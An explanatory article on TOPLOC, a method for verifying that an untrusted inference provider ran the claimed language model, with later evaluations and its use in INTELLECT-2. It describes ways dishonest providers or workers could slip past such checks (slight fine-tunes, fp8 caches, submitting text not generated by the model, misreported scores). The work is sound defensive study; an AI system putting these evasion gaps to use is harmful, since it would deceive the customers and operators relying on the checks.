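# TOPLOC: checking that an untrusted provider ran the claimed language model

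## How TOPLOC works

TOPLOC is a method for checking that a company selling access to a language model ran the model it advertised. The company (the provider) keeps a small record of the model's internal numbers while the model generates text. Anyone else who has the same model (the verifier) can later recompute those numbers from the finished text and compare them with the record. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at Prime Intellect, a company that trains and runs AI models on computers belonging to many different owners, introduced the method in *TOPLOC* in January 2025. They presented a later version of the paper, with Max Ryabinin of Together AI as an additional co-author, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

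### What a buyer of inference cannot see

Inference means running a trained model to get output. Many models have public weights, the learned numbers that define the model, but the larger ones need hardware that few people own. So users send their prompts to a provider and see only the text it returns.

A provider can secretly change what it runs in several ways. It can store the weights in fewer bits (quantization), which saves memory and time but somewhat lowers quality. It can compress the cache of intermediate results that the model keeps during a long conversation. It can swap in a smaller model, or one that someone has fine-tuned to favour a product or an opinion. It can also add a hidden system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. Ong and colleagues point out that providers have a commercial motive for each of these changes, and all of them still produce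 fluent text. A user who gets a bad answer cannot tell whether the claimed model is weak or the provider made one of these changes.

Checking matters even when providers are honest, because they can make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same problem, cites tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. Some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of how the model called external tools. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely next words, so replies to English prompts sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. TOPLOC would probably have missed that bug because it checks the model's internal numbers, not how the provider picks words from them. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges this limit.

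TOPLOC checks which model a provider ran by examining the computation itself. One alternative is to plant a fingerprint in the model and query for it, but a provider can recognise such queries and run the claimed model only for them. Another is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which give cryptographic certainty but require far too much computation for large models.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. TOPLOC uses the activations from the last hidden layer, which the model then turns into probabilities for the next token. These activations depend on the model's weights, the number format, and all the earlier text, including any hidden prompt. A verifier could check them directly, but there are too many for a provider to hand over in full. For 100,000 queries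 of 4,096 tokens each on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, Ong and colleagues put the total at 6.7 terabytes.

### Why an ordinary hash fails

The standard way to shrink a record is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short string and gives a completely different string if even one bit of the file changes. An earlier scheme called VeriSplit hashes activations this way. But two computers correctly running the same model on the same text do not produce the same bits, so their hashes differ.

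The reason is that computers store fractions with limited precision. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that gives its scale as a power of two, and a mantissa that gives its digits. Language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and only seven mantissa bits. Between 1 and 2 it has 128 values, about 0.008 apart. When a sum falls between two neighbouring values, the hardware rounds it, and it may round again at the next addition.

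So the order of addition can change the final bits of a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in bf16. The first sums 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Adding 0.1 and −0.1 first leaves 0.2, which bf16 stores as about 0.2002, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracting 0.1 gives about 0.2012. The second sums 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Starting with the two small numbers gives 1.0078, but starting with 1.0 gives exactly 1, because each small number is too small to change 1.0 after rounding. In fp32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, both orders of the second sum give the same result.

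A model adds up thousands of terms at a time, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums into pieces to compute them in parallel. How it splits them depends on factors unrelated to the provider's honesty, including how busy the server is, the type of chip, the software versions and the number of GPUs that share the model. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces a case in real code where the number of requests in a batch determines how many pieces a sum is split into. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries choose different routines for different chips, and that the matrix units in successive Nvidia generations round their internal sums in different, officially undocumented ways.

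These differences start out tiny but can change the generated text. Yuan and colleagues ran one small reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token to remove chance. Across the twelve, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percent in bf16 and zero in fp32. The outputs diverge where two candidate tokens nearly tie. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75 percent to 43.91, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, and the two texts differed from that token on. In a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, running one prompt 1,000 times through the same software produced 80 different answers.

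A verifier who reran the prompt and compared texts or hashes would therefore reject many honest providers. One alternative is to force every machine to add in the same order. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that this largely works when the hardware and software stay fixed, in which case a verifier can simply rerun the model and require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect that checks with some tolerance will still be necessary, since real services mix GPU types and custom code. That seems right for a network of strangers' machines, which is what Prime Intellect had in mind.

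### Why large activations survive

TOPLOC tolerates rounding differences between GPUs by checking only the largest activations. In each layer, the model twice adds a new result to a running total, once after the attention step and once after the block that follows. When the two numbers nearly cancel, the remainder is mostly rounding error, and it may be exactly zero on one GPU and a small non-zero number on another. Ong and colleagues attribute most of the error in bf16 models to this effect, known as catastrophic cancellation.

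Large activations are much less sensitive to the order of addition than small ones. If the order shifts a result by 0.01, it can double an activation of 0.01 or reduce it to zero. Near 20, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so the same shift changes the last bit at most. In a test on 2,000 queries, Ong and colleagues found that exponent errors became more common as they included smaller activations.

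TOPLOC is "locality-sensitive", meaning that it lets a checker see when two inputs are close, whereas a cryptographic hash maps similar inputs to very different outputs. Two honest runs of a model should agree on all but a few of the largest activations, and roughly on their values.

### Building a TOPLOC proof

The provider makes one TOPLOC proof for the prompt and one for every 32 new tokens. These are usually called proofs, but they provide statistical evidence rather than a mathematical demonstration.

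1. Collect the last-layer activations for the block. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 per token, so a block has 131,072, and each gets an index from 0 to 131,071.
2. Pick the 128 activations of largest magnitude, and note the index and value of each. For this purpose a value is just its 16 bits, read as a whole number.
3. Find a modulus, a number *m* such that dividing the 128 indices by *m* leaves 128 different remainders.
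4. Fit a polynomial that returns each value when one plugs in the remainder of its index.
5. Store *m* and the polynomial's coefficients, and throw the rest away.

The polynomial saves space. A plain list of the 128 pairs would need four bytes for each index and two for each value, a total of 768 bytes, two thirds of them for indices. But the verifier can work out the indices if its own run is close to the provider's. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through any 128 points with different horizontal positions, and it has 128 coefficients. These coefficients encode the values, so the record doesn't need to include the indices.

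TOPLOC does all of this in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. This keeps rounding errors out of the polynomial itself and keeps every coefficient small enough to fit in two bytes.

A toy example uses three activations instead of 128. The largest activations have the values 3, 9 and 4, at indices 5, 17 and 30. The provider needs a modulus that gives each index a different remainder. A modulus of 12 fails because 5 and 17 both leave a remainder of 5, but 11 works, giving 5, 6 and 8. These remainders are the *x* values for the polynomial, which the provider builds one point at a time. The constant 3 is correct at *x* = 5. Adding 6(*x* − 5) keeps that value and gives 9 at *x* = 6. Adding *b*(*x* − 5)(*x* − 6) keeps both values, and *b* is chosen so that the total at *x* = 8 is 4 modulo 11. That total is 21 + 6*b*, so *b* = 10 works, since 81 = 7 × 11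 + 4. Multiplied out and reduced modulo 11, the polynomial is 10*x*² + 6*x* + 9. The provider stores the modulus, 11, and the coefficients, 10, 6 and 9.

| Index | Remainder mod 11 | Original value | 10*x*² + 6*x* + 9 | Result mod 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 289 | 3 |
| 17 | 6 | 9 | 405 | 9 |
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 697 | 4 |
| 40 | 7 | not in the set | 541 | 2 |

In the last row, a verifier whose own run puts index 40 among the largest three still gets a value, 2, but it is unrelated to any activation. In the real scheme, this unrelated value has 16 bits, eight of which are an exponent, so its exponent matches that of the verifier's activation only about once in 256 tries. A wrong index therefore nearly always causes an exponent mismatch.

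Comparing two proofs directly would be a mistake, because similar values can produce polynomials with very different coefficients. If rounding changes the middle value in the toy case from 9 to 10, the polynomial becomes 4*x*² + 7*x*, and every coefficient changes. Only evaluating the polynomial shows how close the values still are. At 5, 6 and 8 it returns 3, 10 and 4, so only the middle value differs, by one.

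A proof for 32 tokens consists of 128 two-byte coefficients and a two-byte modulus, which total 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token. The raw bf16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B for the same 32 tokens take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, roughly a thousand times as much. For the 100,000 long queries whose activations would fill 6.7 terabytes, the proofs take about 3.3 gigabytes.

### Two details that the released code settles

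The paper does not make clear whether the 128 activations come from a single token in each block or from all 32 tokens pooled together. The search routine that Ong and colleagues print usually returns 65,536, which cannot work as the modulus for the polynomial. Fitting a polynomial through arbitrary points repeatedly requires dividing by even numbers, and even numbers have no inverse modulo 65,536. In the toy case, finding *b* meant dividing by 6, which is possible modulo 11 because 6 × 2 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Modulo 65,536, every multiple of 6 leaves an even remainder, so none leaves 1.

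The package page for Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* software has a worked example that uses random numbers in place of a real model. The example has 16 activations per token, a five-token prompt, and ten generated tokens in blocks of three, and it uses the top four activations from each block. It produces five proofs of ten bytes each, one for the prompt and four for the generated tokens.

All five begin with the same two bytes, which encode the modulus, 65,497. Because this number is prime, every number except zero has an inverse modulo 65,497, so the fitting always works. The modulus excludes the 39 highest 16-bit patterns, but in bf16 those all stand for "not a number", so this loses no real activations.

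The second proof covers the first three generated tokens, which have 48 activations between them, at indices 0 to 47. Evaluated modulo 65,497, its polynomial returns −2.375 at index 2, −1.781 at index 6, −2.547 at index 35 and 2.531 at index 44. These are about the sizes expected for the largest of 48 draws from a bell curve. The polynomial returns nothing between 1 and 4 in magnitude at the other 44 indices. Indices 2 and 6 belong to the first token, and 35 and 44 to the third. The software pools the activations of all three tokens and takes the largest, so a token can contribute none, as the second does here.

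Pooling is also why TOPLOC needs to reduce the indices. Within one token of Llama 3.1 8B the indices stop at 4,095, but across a block they run to 131,071, well beyond the modulus of 65,497. Two activations exactly 65,497 places apart would collide. The example contains no such collision, so it doesn't show which modulus the package would use for the coefficients if one occurred.

### Checking a proof

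The verifier needs the model's weights, the prompt, the provider's answer and the proofs. It runs the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, without generating any text, and reads the last-layer activations for every token.

Checking an answer takes much less GPU time than generating it. A model generates text in decode, one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory traffic limits speed more than arithmetic does. Text that already exists can be processed in prefill, a single parallel pass over all its tokens, which according to Karvonen and colleagues often has three to five times the throughput of decode. Prefill does the same mathematics with different GPU routines, which adds another source of small discrepancies that TOPLOC has to tolerate. The verifier can reduce its work further by checking only a random sample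 of answers, as long as the provider cannot tell in advance which ones.

For each block the verifier then picks its own 128 largest activations, reduces their indices by the stored modulus and evaluates the polynomial at each. This gives 128 pairs, each made up of a number from the proof and the verifier's own activation. If the exponents differ, the pair counts as a mismatch. If they agree, the verifier notes the difference between the two mantissas. In bf16 the block fails if any of the following holds:

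- more than 38 of the 128 exponents mismatch;
- the mean mantissa difference is above 10;
- the median mantissa difference is above 8.

The January version of the paper gives 90, not 38, as the limit on exponent mismatches, but 90 was the number of exponents that had to match. Out of 128 exponents, that allows 128 − 90 = 38 mismatches. A limit of 90 mismatches would make the test very lax, and in sample output from an early release of Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* package, a block with a count of 100 passes and a block with a count of 0 fails.

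TOPLOC allows 38 mismatches out of 128 because honest runs produce some. The 128th and 129th largest activations are often nearly equal, and rounding can swap them, which sends the verifier to an index outside the provider's set. Rounding can also move a value across a power of two. For example, 1.992 and 2 are adjacent bf16 values, but they have different exponents, so TOPLOC counts them as a complete mismatch. If the verifier's top indices had nothing in common with the provider's, chance would produce about 0.5 matches out of 128 on average, far below the 90 needed to pass.

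The mantissa limits catch a different discrepancy, in which the right activations rank highest but their values have drifted. One mantissa unit is 1/128 of the power of two at or below the number, so for an activation between 2 and 4, a difference of 10 units is about 0.16. This is loose enough that a uniform one percent error passes comfortably. When Prime Intellect multiplies every activation by 1.01 in the package's example, all the exponents still match and the mean mantissa differences are between 1 and 2 units. For fp32, the January paper sets the mantissa limits at 256 and 128. These limits are far stricter despite the larger numbers, because an fp32 mantissa unit is 65,536 times smaller.

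Ong and colleagues set these thresholds by experiment rather than deriving them from a theorem. They ran models honestly on different hardware, measured the errors, and set the thresholds beyond the largest. The reliability of a pass or a fail therefore depends on how well those runs represent the models, GPUs and kinds of cheating that a verifier will meet in practice.

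## What controlled tests show about its accuracy

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC was 100 percent accurate in their tests, accepting every honest answer and rejecting every dishonest one. But most of the cheating in those tests was fairly blatant. Later papers tried subtler changes, which often went undetected at the published thresholds even when the activations contained enough information to reveal them.

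### The original tests

All the prompts came from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.4 million dialogues that covers factual questions, creative writing and summarising. To see how much honest runs differ, Ong and colleagues generated 512 new tokens for each of 400 prompts. Each answer therefore had 17 proofs, one for the prompt and 16 for the output. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1.

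The provider used one Nvidia A100 (a data-centre GPU), one RTX 4090 (a gaming card) or two RTX 4090s sharing the model. The verifier used the same three setups, which made nine pairings. Another nine pairings combined three software implementations of attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens.

Ong and colleagues then simulated dishonest providers. Some ran a different model from the verifier's, and this test added the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the other three models. Others put a hidden instruction before the user's prompt. These instructions ranged in length from "Always praise tacos" to a paragraph telling the model to recommend a brand of vitamins.

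A block fails if more than 38 of its 128 exponents mismatch. The table gives the result closest to this limit in each test, which is the highest mismatch count for an honest provider and the lowest for a dishonest one.

| Test | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest, across GPU setups | at most 20 |
| Honest, across attention implementations | at most 28 |
| Hidden prompt: praise tacos | at least 67 |
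| Hidden prompt: avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden prompt: advertise vitamins | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The honest runs also stayed within both mantissa limits. The largest mean difference was 6.3, against a limit of 10, and the largest median difference was 4, against a limit of 8.

The worst count from an honest provider, 28, occurred even though the provider and verifier used the same attention software, FlashAttention 2. A verifier therefore can't remove the discrepancies just by copying the provider's software, because decode and prefill still use different GPU routines.

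Swapping in a different model is very easy to detect in these tests because the models were all trained separately, so their largest activations have almost nothing in common. A count of 125 mismatched exponents leaves three that match, and a few blocks would have that many matches by chance. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the claimed model would be a much harder test.

The taco prompt is a better guide to TOPLOC's sensitivity. Its three-word instruction left 61 of the 128 exponents matching in the closest case. A smaller edit, such as one changed word in a long system prompt, could well change too few exponents to reach the detection threshold.

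In a test on 2,000 queries, Ong and colleagues found that rounding affects large activations less than small ones. At the 2,048th token generated by Llama 3.1 8B, exponents matched exactly for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

### Why precision checks work in one direction

The paper's claim to detect changes in precision is based on a comparison of bf16 with fp32. Every answer failed the check when the provider used bf16 and the verifier used fp32, but every answer passed when the precisions were swapped.

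This is because a bf16 number has 16 fewer mantissa bits than an fp32 number. Ong and colleagues filled the missing bits with zeros to compare the two, but the verifier's own fp32 run has computed bits there. The smallest mean difference was 27,892 fp32 units, which is less than half of one bf16 unit but more than a hundred times the fp32 limit of 256. When the provider runs fp32 and the verifier runs bf16, the verifier ignores the extra bits, and the rest is close to the result of an honest bf16 run, with at most 14 exponent mismatches.

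This asymmetry does not harm a buyer, since a provider who computes in fp32 when the buyer expects bf16 has done more work than promised. A bigger problem is that the test does not cover 8-bit or 4-bit precision. Switching to either saves money for a provider whose model already runs in bf16, so it is the change a provider is most likely to hide.

### What "100 percent" leaves open

Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the same honest runs that they report as passing, so those runs were bound to pass. This matters little for the cheating they tested, because any limit on exponent mismatches from 28 to 66 would have separated the honest runs from the altered prompts and swapped models. However, honest setups that they didn't try might exceed the chosen limit of 38 mismatches and fail the check.

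The number of prompts also limits what a perfect score can show. If honest answers failed at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 independent prompts would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰, which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 0.75 percent. By the statisticians' rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error. The 17 proofs from one answer don't count as separate trials because they share the same text. The true rate may be far lower than 0.75 percent, but 400 prompts are too few to show it. At 0.75 percent, a provider that served a million honest answers would have about 7,500 of them rejected.

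Liu (2026) gives a similar caveat in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* about another scheme, which records a model's internal features. It raised no false alarms in 112 honest runs, but Liu notes that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.64 percent.

Even with that caveat, TOPLOC compares well with SVIP, an earlier method that trains a small extra model to recognise the right activations. Ong and colleagues list SVIP's false positive rate as 3 percent and its missed detection rate as 4.41 percent. TOPLOC rejected none of 400 honest answers, while the expected number at a 3 percent rate is about 12.

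The 0.75 percent bound applies only to prompts and answers like those in the test. Mantissa errors grew as the text got longer, because later tokens rely on cached values that already contain small errors. Ong and colleagues call the growth moderate, but their tests across hardware stopped at 512 new tokens. They also warn that a hostile customer could make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors.

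The paper is open about several kinds of cheating that TOPLOC might miss:

- **fp8 inference.** Preliminary experiments could tell fp8 from bf16, but only by a small margin. Ong and colleagues think this may work reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and attention software, and that each answer may need its own threshold.
- **Cache compression.** They did not test it.
- **Slight fine-tunes and minor prompt edits.** They expect these to be much harder to detect than the changes they tried.
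- **Imitation of the last layer.** A smaller model could pass if it reproduced the larger model's final activations. They think this unlikely, since such a model would be about as capable as the original, but they see a possible opening when the larger model is under-trained.

The first two are ordinary ways to cut costs, so a buyer has more reason to worry about them than about a provider serving an entirely different model.

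### Quantization and the fixed threshold

Karvonen and colleagues ran an independent comparison in November 2025, though they were also proposing a rival method. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 UltraChat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They report about a million tokens per configuration, but their detailed tables show roughly 0.4 to 0.8 million.

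The honest runs used A100 GPUs and newer H200s, alone or in groups of four. The dishonest runs included weights quantized to 4 bits and cached values quantized to fp8, neither of which Ong and colleagues had tested.

Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization, but they give no figures for this. They show that TOPLOC's fingerprinting method works much better with a different decision rule. They averaged the discrepancy scores over a batch of tokens and trained a simple classifier for each model to separate honest batches from quantized ones. This detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens, with false positives held to 1 percent.

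A classifier whose only input is one average score is equivalent to a cutoff on that score, so the improvement comes from averaging and from setting the cutoff separately for each model. A single cutoff for every model has to be loose enough for the noisiest one, which would let a provider of a less noisy model cheat substantially without being detected.

Calibration requires someone to decide which runs count as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM, a widely used model-serving program, to Hugging Face's software changed the results about as much as quantizing the cache to fp8. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group. They say that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise. If a verifier accepts it, cache quantization becomes hard to detect.

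*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC with its fixed thresholds. TOPLOC caught nearly all of the altered prompts from the TOPLOC paper but did worse against tampering tailored to last-layer checks, and its overall detection rate was 82.59 percent. In a separate test of ways a provider might cut costs, it caught 97 percent of cases where the provider skipped layers, 73 percent where it approximated the weights, and 62 percent where it passed off 4-bit computation as 16-bit.

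The exact percentages call for some caution. Baser and colleagues were comparing TOPLOC with their own method, for which they report 96.02 percent detection. They also report 0 percent detection for a comparison of the full last-layer activations, even though they describe that method as a high-accuracy upper bound. TOPLOC's proofs are a compressed form of those activations, so the zero is probably a mistake. Still, the 62 percent result for 4-bit computation fits what Karvonen and colleagues say about the fixed threshold.

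A 62 percent detection rate may still be useful, because a provider who quantizes a model to save money will probably do so for every customer, and a verifier can check many answers. If each check independently had a 62 percent chance of catching the provider, the chance of five checks all missing would be less than 1 percent. But the misses may not be independent. If a particular model on particular hardware stays under the threshold, it may do so on almost every answer, and further checks would add little.

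### Fingerprints from random projections

Activation-DiFR, the rival method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses all of a token's activations instead of picking out the largest. Each number in the fingerprint is a weighted sum of those activations, and the provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same random weights.

Suppose a token had only four activations, 3, 1, 2 and 0, and the random weights were 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum would be 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the verifier's run gave 2.2 instead of 2 for the third activation, its sum would be 2.1. A real fingerprint contains several of these sums, each with different weights, and the verifier measures the distance between its own fingerprint and the provider's.

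This works because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a fairly small number of random sums approximately preserves the distances between much longer lists of numbers. Activations that are close together therefore get similar fingerprints, and activations that are far apart usually get different ones.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how many bytes per token each method needed to detect an fp8 cache. The table shows the number needed to reach a detection score of 0.999, with false positives held below 1 percent. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

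| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.312 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 on both sides | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 provider and H200 verifier | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR needs fewer bytes per token than TOPLOC in every row, but in the first two rows both methods need less than one. TOPLOC's actual proofs use about eight bytes per token, so their size is not the obstacle in those two rows. A better decision rule would probably help more than a better fingerprint.

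The test in the last row is harder because honest runs of this model vary more between GPU types. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current software causes this. TOPLOC needed 7.25 bytes per token to score 0.95 on this test and 14.5 to score 0.99. At about its normal size, it would therefore detect most cache quantization but not reach the accuracy in the table.

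These byte counts are only a rough guide to the released software. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from individual tokens and counted one byte for each, whereas Prime Intellect's package pools 32 tokens and stores two bytes for each of the 128 values.

### How much faster checking is

Making the proofs adds very little to the provider's computing time. Ong and colleagues measured 0.26 milliseconds per token for Llama 2 13B. Baser and colleagues timed the same model on an A100 at 10.165 seconds for a 512-token inference, or about 20 milliseconds per token. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an overhead of about 1.3 percent. Liu lists a much higher overhead, about 8 percent.

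In Ong and colleagues' comparison, checking with TOPLOC took 81 milliseconds, the same as checking against a full copy of the activations. The polynomial must therefore add almost nothing to the time spent running the model.

Checking with TOPLOC is sometimes described as up to 100 times faster than generating. Ong and colleagues say only that it is "significantly faster", while Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. These figures are compatible because up to 100 times is plausible for waiting time, while three to five times compares total GPU work.

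Generating a single answer takes hundreds of sequential steps, while checking it takes one parallel pass. If the 81 milliseconds for checking and the 10.165 seconds for generation refer to texts of similar length, checking is about 125 times faster. This ratio is only approximate because Ong and colleagues don't give the text length for their figure.

A busy provider, however, generates many users' answers at once on the same GPU. Each time the GPU reads the model's weights from memory, it can use them to compute the next token of every answer. Each user still waits for hundreds of steps, but the answers share the GPU time for each step. Generation therefore takes much less GPU time per answer, which shrinks the advantage of checking to Karvonen and colleagues' figure of three to five times.

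A verifier estimating how much GPU time it needs should use the smaller number. At that ratio, checking every answer would take 20 to 33 percent as much GPU time as generating the answers, and checking a random tenth would take 2 to 3 percent.

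## How it was used in decentralized inference and training

TOPLOC's first large test outside the laboratory was INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained in spring 2025 with the help of volunteers' GPUs. In its launch post, *INTELLECT-2*, the company invited anyone to contribute and gave a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards as an example of sufficient hardware.

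### One rollout in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open model, QwQ-32B. In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, called a rollout, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The training set had 285,000 mathematics and coding problems. Each training step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems.

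Generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. It was also easier to distribute to volunteers, because the machines doing it didn't need to communicate with each other. But a volunteer who secretly ran a smaller model would get credit while doing less work, and would fill the training data with another model's text. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system dealt with this. The provider is a volunteer's machine, which the paper calls a worker, and the verifier is a validator run by Prime Intellect.

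1. The worker asks which training step still needs rollouts and downloads the current weights. It compares a checksum of the download with a published one, so that a corrupted file doesn't get an honest worker into trouble.
2. A fixed formula assigns the worker its problems, based on its address, the step number and how many files it has already submitted.
3. The worker generates the answers in bf16, along with their TOPLOC proofs. It also scores the answers, which for coding problems means running the model's code.
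4. The worker uploads the file, and an entry on a shared ledger alerts the validators.
5. A validator checks the proofs against its own run of the model, and makes several simpler checks.
6. If the file passes, the trainer uses it. If it fails, the system discards the file, imposes a financial penalty on the worker ("slashing") and removes it from the pool.

Making the proofs reduced the workers' output by about 1 percent, close to the 1.3 percent expected from the laboratory timings. The overhead is low partly because the CPU builds each proof while the GPU generates the next tokens. Validation typically took less than a minute, since the validators checked only a random subset of the files. Sending new weights to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, so TOPLOC was not the bottleneck.

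The weights changed only slightly at each step, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tunes to be hard to detect. A passing TOPLOC proof therefore probably could not show whether a worker had used the current weights or the previous ones. This did little harm here. In an earlier experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training on rollouts up to four steps out of date worked as well as training on fresh ones.

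The scores are a more serious problem, because workers calculated them and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues list is that each score falls within set bounds. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so a wrong answer marked 1 would pass this check. TOPLOC would not detect the error, because it checks the model's activations rather than the scores.

Jaghouar and colleagues call the workers "trustless", meaning that Prime Intellect did not have to trust them. The workers still had to trust Prime Intellect, which ran the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers that distributed the weights and the orchestrator that assigned tasks. Only the workers and the ledger were outside its control. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central orchestrator could be a single point of failure and say they plan to replace it with a peer-to-peer design.

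The finished model did slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and coding. It scored 78.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against 76.6 percent for QwQ-32B. Any bad data that got through did not ruin the run, but this is weak evidence for TOPLOC because nobody knows how many workers tried to cheat.

### The model may not have chosen the text

A validator runs the claimed model over the text and checks whether the activations match. A match shows only that the claimed model produces those activations when it reads the text. The activations would also match if a different model or a person had written the text and someone had then run the claimed model over it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe a match as proof of "reconstructability", not "generation authenticity".

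In June 2025, Prime Intellect conceded that the original TOPLOC could not detect when a provider fed in arbitrary text or used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together to save time.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that checking activations still removes most of the motive for cheating, because a provider can't get the right activations without paying to run the claimed model. This seems to overstate the effect, since by their own figures running the claimed model over finished text costs only a fifth to a third as much as generating the text with it.

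INTELLECT-2 had three additional checks that narrow the gap.

The first check concerns how answers end. Long answers take more computation to generate, so a worker might cut them short. The validator requires each answer either to reach the maximum length or to finish with the model's end-of-text token, to which the model must have given a probability above 0.1. This catches an answer that stops at an implausible place, but it can't show that the worker accepted the first plausible stopping point that sampling produced. It can also reject honest answers. If the model gives the end-of-text token a 5 percent chance at some point, honest sampling will stop there one time in twenty, and the answer will fail.

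A second check looks at the probability that the claimed model gave to each token in the text. Honest sampling picks a one-in-a-thousand token only about once in a thousand opportunities, so most of the chosen tokens have probabilities near 1 and few are near 0. Text from a smaller model tends to have a second cluster near 0, from words that the larger model would hardly ever have used. Jaghouar and colleagues give no error rates for this check. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler, related check that averages the same kind of evidence, and found that a dishonest provider could reduce it to near chance by adjusting how randomly the substitute model sampled. A check on the whole distribution may be harder to fool than an average, but it has the same basic difficulty because many different texts have statistics that look right.

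The third check reruns the formula that assigned the problems, which confirms that the worker answered those problems instead of picking easier ones. The check can't detect whether the worker generated several answers to a problem and chose which to submit, because the formula determines only which problems the worker gets.

### Fixing the randomness in advance

A stronger remedy is to remove the provider's freedom in sampling. Much current inference software picks tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gives it.

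In this invented example there are three candidates.

| Token | Model's probability | Score | Random noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 23% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 14% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A verifier who doesn't know the noise has to accept any of the three, since all are reasonably likely. But computers produce "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the same seed and software gets the same numbers. A verifier who knows the seed can work out that the answer should be B. Rounding might shift the scores by 0.01 or so, but B would still win, and an honest provider could get a different answer from the verifier only if the top scores were nearly tied.

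The provider must not be able to choose the seed, because it could then try several and keep the output it liked best. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that customers set the seed for each request.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token scores below the verifier's winner. In the example, a provider who returned A would fall short by 0.5, and one who returned C by 1.6. The verifier caps the largest shortfalls, then averages the results over many tokens. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three possible alternatives. The provider doesn't need to make or store proofs, because the verifier checks the text itself.

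Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes required more tokens, typically between 1,000 and 5,000 for fp8 compression of the cache, because a slightly altered model still picks the same token as the correct one most of the time, often more than 95 percent, and a matching token gives no evidence about the computation behind it. Activations differ even when the tokens match, which is why Karvonen and colleagues' activation fingerprint needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. They recommend using both methods together for the most demanding uses.

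On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model tested, the basic Token-DiFR score could not reliably distinguish a slightly higher sampling temperature (which makes word choice more random) from ordinary differences between GPU types. It could detect the higher temperature when the provider and verifier used the same setup.

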